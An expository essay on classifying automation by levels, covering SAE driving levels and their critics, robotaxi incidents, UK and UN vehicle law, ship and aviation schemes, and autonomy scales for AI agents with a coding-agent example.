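Car buyers are more likely to see a system's brand name than the definition of its SAE level. In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five level 2 systems. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names. Since all five systems were level 2, the difference came from the names.

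Owners can misunderstand their cars too. Canellas and Haga cite a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance. Many were willing to look away from the road or do other things while using it. The researchers thought these owners might not have understood that they still had to pay attention. But some may have understood and taken the risk anyway, and a better label wouldn't change their behaviour.

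SAE's numbers have their own problems as labels. Wendling described J3016 as an engineering standard that was "not really aimed at the general public", but SAE International lists usefulness in the media and public discourse among the document's principles. The committee has also published a simplified chart for laypeople, and Wendling expected an icon for the levels to appear eventually on the window stickers of new cars. She conceded that her colleagues had failed to find a way to draw object and event detection and response. This is the part of driving that separates level 2 from level 3, and the part a buyer most needs to understand.

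Popular summaries often replace SAE's definitions with phrases that are easier to picture. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026), a guide in the Russian business newspaper, labels levels 1 to 4 "hands on", "hands off", "eyes off" and "mind off". "Eyes off" is a fair summary of level 3. But SAE doesn't mention hands in its definition of level 2, and many level 2 cars require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Someone who learned the levels from these phrases could conclude that any level 2 car allows hands-free driving.

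Carmakers and their suppliers have added their own grades. "Level 2+", and sometimes "level 2++", usually refers to a feature that can steer, change lanes and drive hands-free over long distances while the driver watches. Wendling rejected such terms, telling SAE International that "there are no in-betweens". A feature is at level 2 or below if the driver has to pay attention, and at level 3 or above otherwise.

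She is right about the driver's duty. The plus sign suggests that a car is partly at level 3, when the driver is still just as responsible for watching the road. But the companies are also trying to describe a real difference between level 2 features. A feature that only keeps a car in its lane and one that can handle an entire motorway journey are both at level 2, although buyers will pay very different prices for them. SAE wants people to express the difference by describing the operational design domain, but advertisers won't do that. The more capable feature may also need better monitoring to counter complacency.

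The confusion over the term therefore comes partly from marketing and partly from the scale itself. SAE could reduce it by publishing a separate label for the conditions in which a feature works, though advertisers would probably still prefer the plus sign.

### The conditions behind a driverless car

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who study the social side of technology, made a broader objection in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020). They argued that the levels present progress as movement towards a fully independent car. Every vehicle depends on particular roads, maps, rules and people, and the levels hide this dependence.

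SAE can answer that this is why it requires a description of the operational design domain. The 2021 edition also distinguishes a *remote driver*, who operates a driverless car from a distance, from a *remote assistant*, who gives it information or advice. In Wendling's example, a driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, with a double yellow line beside it. The feature is at level 3 if a person in a control room steers the car round with a joystick, but at level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

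Her example supports Stayton and Stilgoe's argument as much as it answers it. Both cars stay behind the parked vehicle until a person in the control room replies. A city can't learn from the label "Level 4" how many assistants the company employs, how quickly they respond or what happens if many cars call at once.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Cars operated by Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and that the number of requests had created a backlog. The cars were at level 4 throughout. The larger system of cars, staff and communications failed, and its capacity did not depend on the cars' level.

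A level 4 label also indicates who performs the fallback, but not how well. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it made her injuries worse because the system had not recognised that she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024.

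Driverless taxis have had more success than level 3 cars. According to Kommersant, Waymo became the first company to offer level 4 taxis to the public in 2020, and by the end of 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. No system had reached level 5 by early 2026.

The industry has started to write guidance for the remote assistants who support these cars. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which belongs to an affiliate of SAE, published a voluntary guide on how to train and assess assistants, design their interfaces and look after their wellbeing (AVSC, 2026). A company could comply with J3016 without doing any of this. The existence of a separate guide suggests that companies needed more information than the level alone provided about the human work that driverless cars require.

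### The retreat from level 3

If the levels were steps that the industry had to climb in order, level 3 cars would have become common before driverless taxis did. Honda sold the first level 3 car in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW followed. By the spring of 2026 the German companies were withdrawing. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) gives the position of three makers:

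| Maker | Level 3 feature | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | Personal Pilot | BMW is discontinuing it in the 2026 version of the 7 Series |
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot | S&P Global expected the company to drop it from the 2026 versions of the S-Class and EQS |
| Stellantis | AutoDrive | The company shelved it in 2025 |

The features cost €6,000 to €7,000, and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Their main benefit was that drivers could read in traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz later raised Drive Pilot's limit to 95 km/h, but it still worked only in certain places and conditions. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that there wasn't enough demand to make level 3 profitable, though the company would return to it if that changed.

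Regulation added to the difficulty. The UN has extended R157 to speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes, but each country has to adopt the extension, and S&P Global found that only a few had, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. A separate UN regulation, R171, covers advanced level 2 features and permits hands-free motorway driving if the car constantly monitors the driver. Makers can introduce those features more widely because the driver remains responsible.

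S&P Global treats liability as the main dividing line, because the maker is liable when a level 3 feature is driving. That liability comes from national laws, not from J3016, but it gives the makers of cars A and B a strong commercial reason to choose level 2. With the same sensors, they can sell a feature that works on more roads and at higher speeds, and leave the driver liable for its mistakes.

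The retreat doesn't prove that Inagaki and Sheridan were right. The makers gave up for lack of sales, and S&P Global reports no pattern of failed takeovers. With so few cars in such limited use, though, a dangerous weakness in handovers might never have become apparent. The safety and commercial problems are also connected, because a low speed limit makes it easier for a car to handle an emergency without its driver but also makes the feature hardly worth buying.

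S&P Global notes that carmakers from China to North America still plan to introduce level 3. China has approved its first national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, which takes effect in July 2027. According to *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*, a report by the Russian motoring publication Motorpage, the automation will have to be as safe as an attentive and skilled driver. Makers will also have to explain the level of automation, the system's limits and the driver's role in the manual, on their websites and on the car's screens.

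## From 2020: classifying by control and responsibility

Liability gives carmakers a reason to prefer level 2 to level 3, but SAE's levels leave liability to national law. Since 2020, several researchers and regulators have classified machines by what a person still controls and who is responsible for the result. Some dropped numbered levels, while others kept them for part of the classification.

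### Control and automation on separate axes

The ten-level scale runs from human control to computer control, so adding automation seems to take control away from people. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, repeated this view in his own textbook before rejecting it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he plots human control and computer automation on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both.

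| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano | Phone camera |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap | Airbag |

A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands. But the user sees the picture before taking it, can touch the screen to move the focus, and can edit the result. Shneiderman accepts that some tasks belong elsewhere on the chart. An airbag has to inflate faster than a person can react, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves.

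He also warns against going too far along either axis. His example of excessive automation is the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. The manual didn't describe the software, and Boeing hadn't trained pilots to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple guard could prevent. On some aircraft, for instance, pilots can't engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

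His most detailed example is a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients, which he designs four ways:

| Design | Human control | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine | Low | Low |
| A machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors | Low | High |
| The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents doses that are too frequent or too large in total | High | Low |
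| The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose and explains the limits, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices | High | High |

One objection is that some decisions can have only one final authority. Suppose a patient with the fourth device squeezes the trigger again three minutes after the last dose, and the software blocks the new dose. The patient has no control over that decision, even though the design scores high on both axes. If the software allowed the dose, the patient could overdose.

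The design still deserves some of its high score, because pain relief involves many decisions. The patient decides when to ask, the software sets the dose, and the staff deal with failures and review the records. Designers can assign each decision to the person or software best placed to make it. Shneiderman's claim therefore holds for a whole system but not for a single decision on which the person and the machine disagree. That conflict matters less when people can easily undo a mistake, as they can with a bad photograph but not with morphine already in a patient's blood.

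The chart also doesn't specify whose control it measures. Shneiderman hopes that by 2040 cars will combine high automation with high human control, and he suggests that regional centres could supervise thousands of them, much as air traffic controllers supervise flights. People would have a good deal of control over such a car, but its passenger might have less control than the driver of a 1980 car had.

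Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and automation but doesn't supply them. Without them, two designers can disagree about whether the fourth device gives patients as much control as the third, which lets them largely determine their own dose. The chart can still lead a team to consider designs it would miss with a single scale.

He is less fair to the older models. He describes full automation as the underlying goal of the four-stage model, although Parasuraman and his colleagues had recommended limits on automated decisions in risky situations. He also rejects the coactive design group's view of computers as partners, because he thinks it obscures human responsibility. But his design rules include a continuous display of what matters, feedback on each action and a way to reverse mistakes, which would give people much of the observability and directability that the group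 wanted.

### Koopman's operating modes

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his classification on the driver's responsibilities. *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) proposed five modes for use with consumers and legislators, and kept the SAE levels for engineers.

| Mode | What the person does | Who keeps the driving safe | Who handles other safety |
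|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drives, with help | Person | Person |
| Supervised | Watches the road and takes over instantly if something goes wrong | Person | Person |
| Automated | May ignore the road | Vehicle | Person |
| Autonomous | Nothing | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Road testing | Supervises a prototype, after special training | Person | Person |

"Other safety" includes fastening children's seat belts, securing cargo and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. SAE's levels leave these jobs out. A shuttle that needs a conductor to look after its passengers and a delivery vehicle with nobody aboard could both be level 4, but Koopman would call the shuttle automated and the delivery vehicle autonomous.

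SAE gives a prototype the level its maker intends to sell, but Koopman's road testing mode classifies it by what the employee at the wheel is doing. Koopman also makes the testing organisation responsible for safety, including choosing, training and monitoring the employee.

He is more lenient towards ordinary drivers than the table suggests. In the supervised mode, the driver is responsible unless the car does something dangerous that a reasonable driver couldn't have corrected. He also thinks untrained drivers can safely supervise only motorway-style driving, and that a car that turns at junctions should usually count as a test vehicle. That would exclude some driver assistance already on sale. He offers no crash data for this limit, but it shows how defining a category by the person's job can raise the question of whether anyone can do that job.

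Koopman's treatment of level 3 is more debatable. He puts it in the supervised mode because he reads the SAE standard as requiring the driver to monitor the vehicle and take over even without notice. SAE lets the driver look away from the road, although they must still notice some mechanical faults. Koopman is right, however, that companies use "level 3" for different things. Some mean a car that will stop safely if the driver does nothing, and others don't promise this.

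The modes have also varied somewhat. autoevolution's *AV Safety Expert Proposes a New Classification for Autonomy Levels* describes a version with only four: driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. Koopman still uses SAE's level numbers when convenient, as in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*.

A classification can keep levels and still describe the person's role. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE standard, explains that someone using a level 3 feature has to drive when prompted to stay safe. With a level 4 feature, they may have to drive when prompted to reach their destination, but not to stay safe. A buyer could understand that distinction without learning about the dynamic driving task.

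### The UK's user-in-charge

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* writes similar distinctions into law, but uses one threshold, the self-driving test, instead of a series of levels. A vehicle passes if its designers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the driving in order to intervene immediately.

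SAE's level depends on the role the maker intends for the system, but the UK test also requires the vehicle to perform well enough. The result applies only to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in towns. The government must publish safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Every feature that passes the test gets one of two modes:

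- **User-in-charge:** someone in the vehicle is in a position to control it but isn't doing so.
- **No-user-in-charge:** the vehicle needs nobody aboard who could drive, but a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

The Act also specifies who is responsible for the vehicle. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. In the no-user-in-charge mode, the licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Koopman's table assigns these duties to "the vehicle", which a regulator can't fine or question.

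The operator's licence covers oversight of the vehicles, which a level 4 label leaves out. When the San Francisco power cut left Waymo's cars waiting for remote workers, the number of workers mattered more than the cars' level. Under the UK scheme, a regulator could hold an operator responsible for a delay like this. Anyone who uses a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, and without licensed oversight, can go to prison for up to two years, or up to life if the vehicle kills someone.

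The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024 and, according to its official notes, largely follows a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Most of the scheme could not take effect until ministers had written detailed regulations. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

### An occupant who doesn't respond

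The difference between the UK scheme and Koopman's modes is easiest to see when a car needs help and its occupant isn't paying attention. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway under an authorised user-in-charge feature, and the woman in the driver's seat has fallen asleep. The car detects roadworks it can't handle and issues what the Act calls a *transition demand*, an instruction to take control before a set period ends.

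Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), sets out when she is immune from prosecution for the way the car is driven. Part 1 tells the government what to require of the car. Together they divide the duties as follows:

| Moment | What the rules must require of the car | The occupant's position |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | Drive safely and legally | Immune for the car's driving |
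| During the transition period | Keep driving safely, make the demand noticeable, and allow enough time to prepare and take over | Still immune |
| When the period ends | Alert her again | Loses immunity for what happens next |
| After the period ends | Deal safely with her failure to take over | Immune again if an offence results from the car's breach of this duty |
| If she takes over before the period ends | Nothing further, since she is driving | Responsible for her own driving, but until the period ends still immune for the effects of the car's earlier mistakes if she drives carefully and competently |
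| If she takes over late | Nothing further, since she is driving | Responsible for her own driving, and no longer immune for the effects of the car's earlier mistakes, unless an offence results from its failure to deal safely with her not taking over in time |

If the car pulls over and stops safely, there is probably no driving offence. If it carries on into the roadworks and injures someone, prosecutors will ask whether the car broke the requirement to deal safely with an occupant who doesn't respond. If it did, the woman keeps her immunity even though she slept through the demand, and the government could suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

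To rely on the basic immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. For the exception covering a car that failed to cope, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exception doesn't apply. A sleeping occupant could hardly describe what the car did, so she would depend on its records.

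The immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so being drunk could still be an offence, and the Act treats her as the driver for other purposes. She also commits an offence if she switches the feature on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state. This resembles Koopman's "other safety", since she has to notice a bald tyre before she sets off even though she doesn't have to watch the road.

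Koopman's modes would give simpler answers:

| | Supervised | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Was she allowed to stop watching? | No | Yes |
| Who must keep the car safe if she doesn't respond? | She must, within a reasonable driver's ability | The vehicle |
| Who answers for a driving error after the demand? | Usually she does | She doesn't |
| Who must see that the passengers have fastened their seat belts? | She must | She must |

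The UK's user-in-charge most resembles the occupant in the automated mode, because the government must require the car to cope without her. But an occupant in the automated mode doesn't become responsible for the car's errors by ignoring a request to drive, whereas the user-in-charge can become responsible once the time allowed for responding ends. She therefore has a reason to respond, though the maker still has a reason to plan for occupants who don't.

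That makes the Act fairer to her than a rule that simply returned responsibility when the car sounded an alarm. It is also harder to explain to a buyer. She can stop watching but must respond when the car demands that she take over, and her legal position if she misses a demand depends on technical requirements she has probably never read.

### UN rules for assistance and automation

The UN's vehicle regulations use SAE's levels in one place and new categories in another. Governments agree on these regulations in a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance that can both steer and control speed for a sustained period. It took effect in September 2024, and countries that apply it use it to approve new types of vehicle before they go on sale.

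The introduction places these systems at SAE level 2 to explain why the driver must keep supervising them. The level limits which systems the regulation covers, and the regulation adds requirements that aren't in SAE's definition of level 2. The car must monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, give warnings, and stop if the driver doesn't respond.

For fully automated driving, the UN forum approved new rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for "fully autonomous driving systems". That description is slightly misleading, because the rules also cover features that may need a person to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a summary of an SAE proposal on how to interpret the rules, they distinguish two types:

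- **ADSF-1:** the feature's fallback may rely on a person.
- **ADSF-2:** the feature doesn't include a fallback that requires a person, although there may be people in the car.

This distinction resembles the line between SAE levels 3 and 4, but its consequences are different. Under the SAE proposal, both types must aim to stop the car in a safe place, in compliance with traffic rules, after it leaves the conditions it was designed for. SAE's definition of level 3 doesn't include this requirement. The new categories therefore keep the useful distinction between systems that may rely on a person and those that may not, but they don't let the maker leave everything else to that person.

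Under the rules, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also run an auditable safety management system, record data and report serious events after the cars go on sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely on these measures more than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

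Their legal effect depends on which of two treaties a country has joined. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that under a 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for members to recognize each other's approvals. Its members are expected to start incorporating all or part of the text into their own law, or explain in writing why they can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

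The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, had not taken effect by autumn 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gave the agreement's members six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them object. UN officials expected it to enter into force in January 2027.

China plans to put levels back into its national version. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that China's mandatory standards will build on the UN text, with more detailed requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems. A proposed UN document on AI in vehicles would also vary human oversight and fallback by SAE level, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

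### Ships and aircraft

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its treaties to find rules that autonomous ships might break. It finished the review in 2021.

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew, with some automated processes and decision support | Yes |
| 2 | People at another location | Yes, and they can take over |
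| 3 | People at another location | No |
| 4 | The ship's own operating system | No one needs to operate it |

These degrees suited the review because many maritime rules assume that a master and crew are on board. A rule requiring a lookout, for example, raises different questions when the only people watching are ashore. But the list mixes where people are with how much of the work the machine does. A ship at degree 3 might have simple remote controls and little automation, while a ship at degree 1 could steer itself across an ocean with its crew on board. The IMO recognised that a ship might operate at more than one degree during a voyage.

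The four degrees do not themselves place duties on shipowners. A separate code for autonomous ships is meant to do that, and its drafts do not organize requirements by degree. They require an owner to set out how the ship will operate, which functions will be automatic or remote, and the conditions in which each can work. In 2023 an IMO working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene, so a human would have final authority at all four degrees. Under the IMO's 2025 timetable, a voluntary code was due in May 2026 and a mandatory one would be in force from January 2032.

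The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone the other way and written new levels for AI. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning describes them roughly as follows:

| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Helps a person gather or interpret information |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps a person decide and choose actions |
| 2A | Human–AI cooperation | Does set tasks to help a person reach their goal |
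| 2B | Human–AI collaboration | Works with a person towards a shared goal, and can adjust the plan and division of work as they go |
| 3 | Advanced automation | Decides and acts with little or no human oversight |

EASA uses the levels to decide what evidence and safeguards an application needs. At level 2B, for example, the person and the software need to share an understanding of the situation and communicate well. The scale therefore includes coordination, which critics often say levels leave out. Shneiderman would presumably object to EASA's term "teaming", but the requirements would matter more to a pilot than the term.

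The 2024 guidance isn't binding. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal guidance on trustworthy AI, which also focused on levels 1 and 2. The level names leave some hard questions open. For example, if a pilot and an AI system disagree about whether to divert around a storm, "collaboration" doesn't determine whose route the aircraft follows, so the designers have to specify that separately.

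### Better design or clearer blame

The UK Act affects how a car is designed as well as who is to blame after a crash. The government can't authorise a vehicle unless it satisfies the self-driving test and meets design requirements. For example, the transition demand has to be noticeable to anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, so an engineer who relied on a chime alone would have to reconsider it for deaf users.

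The Act requires a transition period long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but it doesn't specify the length in seconds. If regulators measure only how quickly people respond, a car could meet the rule and still hand over to someone who can't yet steer steadily, like the drivers in the takeover experiments.

Regulation 171 separates design duties from responsibility even more clearly. The manufacturer must design the system so that any manoeuvre it starts follows national traffic rules, but the driver is still responsible for the manoeuvre. The regulation also acknowledges that drivers supervise less as a system improves, and that current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but can't directly detect whether a driver's mind is wandering.

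These requirements should prevent some bad designs, such as a car that keeps driving while its driver ignores every warning. Nobody can yet compare crash rates before and after the rules to see whether they prevent crashes, because the UK scheme is not fully working and Regulation 185 has not taken effect. Even later, a fair comparison would have to separate the effect of the rules from improvements in the cars.

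Replacing levels also does not remove the incentive to leave the driver liable. A British carmaker could still save money by not seeking authorisation for a capable feature and selling it as driver assistance instead. The driver would then have to watch the road and would have no immunity, much as with level 2.

Drivers may also misunderstand the boundary, whatever the law calls it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, warned that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. Some then pay less attention, while others distrust the system and switch it off. Regulation 171 therefore discourages makers from using marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading, but it states that there is no guarantee drivers will read or understand the instructions.

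### Doing without an ordered scale

Without levels, regulators mainly lose a common shorthand. For example, a motorway feature might drive while the car's owner sleeps, and pull over safely without help if it can't continue. The owner then drives again for the last few miles home.

| Scheme | Likely category |
|---|---|
| SAE | Level 4 |
| Koopman | Autonomous while the owner sleeps, provided the car also handles other safety |
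| UK | User-in-charge, unless a licensed operator oversees the journey |
| UN Regulation 185 | ADSF-2 |

Each label describes something different, so none can simply replace another. A reader can't tell from the British category that the car can cope without its owner, or from the UN category that the owner may have duties under British law. An insurer comparing accidents in several countries would have to translate between the categories, and could easily make mistakes because the UK's user-in-charge mode can include features that SAE puts at level 3 and others that it puts at level 4.

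An ordered scale also lets a legislator write one rule for "level 3 and above" and a regulator ask for more evidence at each step. EASA's levels serve that purpose. The UK has less need of levels because its main legal question, whether the driver must monitor the car, has only two answers. The UK's two modes then determine whether a person in the vehicle or a licensed operator has to deal with problems.

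Regulators could keep a number for comparison and make approval depend on the specific duties. Regulation 171 already does this for driver assistance. It uses level 2 to define its scope, then requires driver monitoring and an automatic stop. China's planned standards could do the same for automated driving. But lawmakers and advertisers may repeat the number and leave out the duties, as they have often done with SAE's levels.

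## From 2023: levels of autonomy for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as programs that search the web, edit files or send messages. A chatbot can tell a developer how to fix a bug, while an agent can open the file, change the code and check that it works. Agent developers therefore have to decide when a person should be involved, as carmakers and aviation regulators did before them.

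Companies define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes independence part of the meaning. Under a definition based on tool use, software that asks permission before every step is still an agent. Since 2023, researchers have written several scales for how independently agents work, and the same level number can mean very different things on different scales.

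### Capability and autonomy

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) sets out a scheme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The scheme grades a system's performance and generality, and treats autonomy separately because a capable system doesn't have to act alone.

Morris and colleagues rate a system's performance by comparing it with skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the thresholds for general systems: the 50th percentile for "competent", the 90th for "expert", the 99th for "virtuoso" (which Morris and colleagues later renamed "exceptional"), and better than every human for "superhuman". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an appraisal of definitions of AGI, credits the scheme with stating exactly how autonomy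 fits in, but says the link between percentiles and levels is unfinished. Morris and colleagues also left open what share of tasks a system must pass to receive a grade.

Their autonomy scale has six levels:

| Level | The AI's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The person does everything |
| 1 | Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does a substantial part, but only when a person asks |
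| 3 | Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose among the levels. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone learning to drive will need a car that can't drive itself. The choice can also vary with circumstances, so one system may work at several levels.

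Morris and colleagues call the older scales, including the four-stage model, "computer-centric" because they are based on how much control a designer hands over to the computer. This overstates the contrast, since the names of their own levels describe the AI's role, and automation was already evaluated by its effects on the operator in the four-stage model. Their more useful addition is a list of risks to people at each level, such as lost skills at level 1, excessive trust at level 2 and one-sided attachments to AI companions at level 3.

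### The user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name their levels after the user's role instead. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They illustrate the levels with a user who asks for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
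|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views, and the user can request changes but may have no way to take over |
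| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read a log or switch the agent off |

The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, which supports their argument that autonomy is a design decision. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. One that can use many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

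Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise. They don't present level 5 as the goal, and think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Exceptions might include an agent in a sealed test environment, or material so complex that a user's intervention would introduce errors.

They also propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would give an independent body a working agent and evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate, which would lapse if the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment.

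*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses all five levels to manage risk and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But a higher level doesn't always mean more risk, as an example from Feng and colleagues shows. An agent that can earn money entirely by itself is at level 5, while one that fails unless its user clicks "approve" is at level 4. If the user always clicks, the two agents pose similar risks.

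Not every new scale includes the user. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds only for the machine. To reach its second grade, an agent must handle at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly. A developer could meet both requirements without considering who will supervise the agent.

### Levels for AI scientists

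King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposed a scale for systems that automate research. It grades how much people intervene in the scientific process:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | Set the question, form hypotheses, design experiments and draw conclusions |
| 1 | One limited task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
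| 2 | Several connected tasks | Run the research programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, then updates its model | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Forms its own secondary questions and pursues them | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Don't intervene in the discovery process |

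Eve, a robot that King's group built for drug discovery, used the results of each round of experiments to choose the next. People had set its targets and laboratory tests in advance, so it fits level 3.

King warns against treating the levels as a measure of merit. A level 3 system could make an important discovery while a level 5 system produced trivial or incorrect work. King therefore wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk.

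The scale still combines two changes. Between levels 1 and 3, the system takes over more steps of the research. From level 3 to level 5, it mainly gains a wider choice of questions. So it is hard to rank a robot that does every step of a narrow project against a program that proposes bold questions but leaves the experiments to people. The column for people also focuses on those who direct the research, though a laboratory needs somebody to refill and repair the robots.

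### A limit for each kind of action

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets the highest level of autonomy allowed for each kind of action, rather than grading whole agents. It covers AI that writes, protects and attacks software. Level 0 is manual work. The other levels depend on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone can undo it, whether a person has time to review the action, whether something independent of the agent can check it, and whether an attacker could influence it.

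| Highest level | How the action happens | When the scheme allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent acts, and people hear about it later or not at all | An error would do little harm, reversal is automatic and fast, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
| 3 | The agent acts within limits that a person set beforehand, and a person can stop it | The action fails one of the conditions for level 4, or there is no time for review but the action is easy to reverse or check |
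| 2 | The agent prepares the action, and a person approves it each time | An error would be serious or hard to reverse, and there is time to review |
| 1 | The agent advises, and a person decides and acts | No good independent check exists, and either an error would be serious or attackers could influence the action |

A few decisions always belong to people, including what the software is supposed to do, how wide the agent's limits are and whether to replace the model.

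Ghanem accepts high autonomy for some tasks. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced acceptable patches for 68% of those they found. Searching for flaws in an isolated copy of a program can therefore be at level 4, while probing a company's live systems needs a person's approval for each target. The scheme is a reasoned proposal that draws on other people's experiments and includes no new ones. It also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "little harm", so two companies could set different limits for the same action.

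### A coding agent on two scales

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its website. The agent reads project files without asking. It shows a developer its plan for each change, revises the plan in response to comments, and edits a separate copy of the code. It then runs tests on an isolated machine and asks the developer to approve the new version before deploying it to the public site. The grades below are illustrative.

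| Action | User's role and level (Feng and colleagues) | Highest level allowed (Ghanem) |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Observer, 5 | 4 for ordinary files that only staff can change; lower for passwords or text from outsiders |
| Edit code | Consultant, 3 | 3 for routine code with reliable tests and an independent reviewer; 2 for the login system |
| Run tests | Observer, 5 | 4 on an isolated machine |
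| Deploy | Approver, 4 | 3 with reliable tests and automatic rollback; otherwise 2 |

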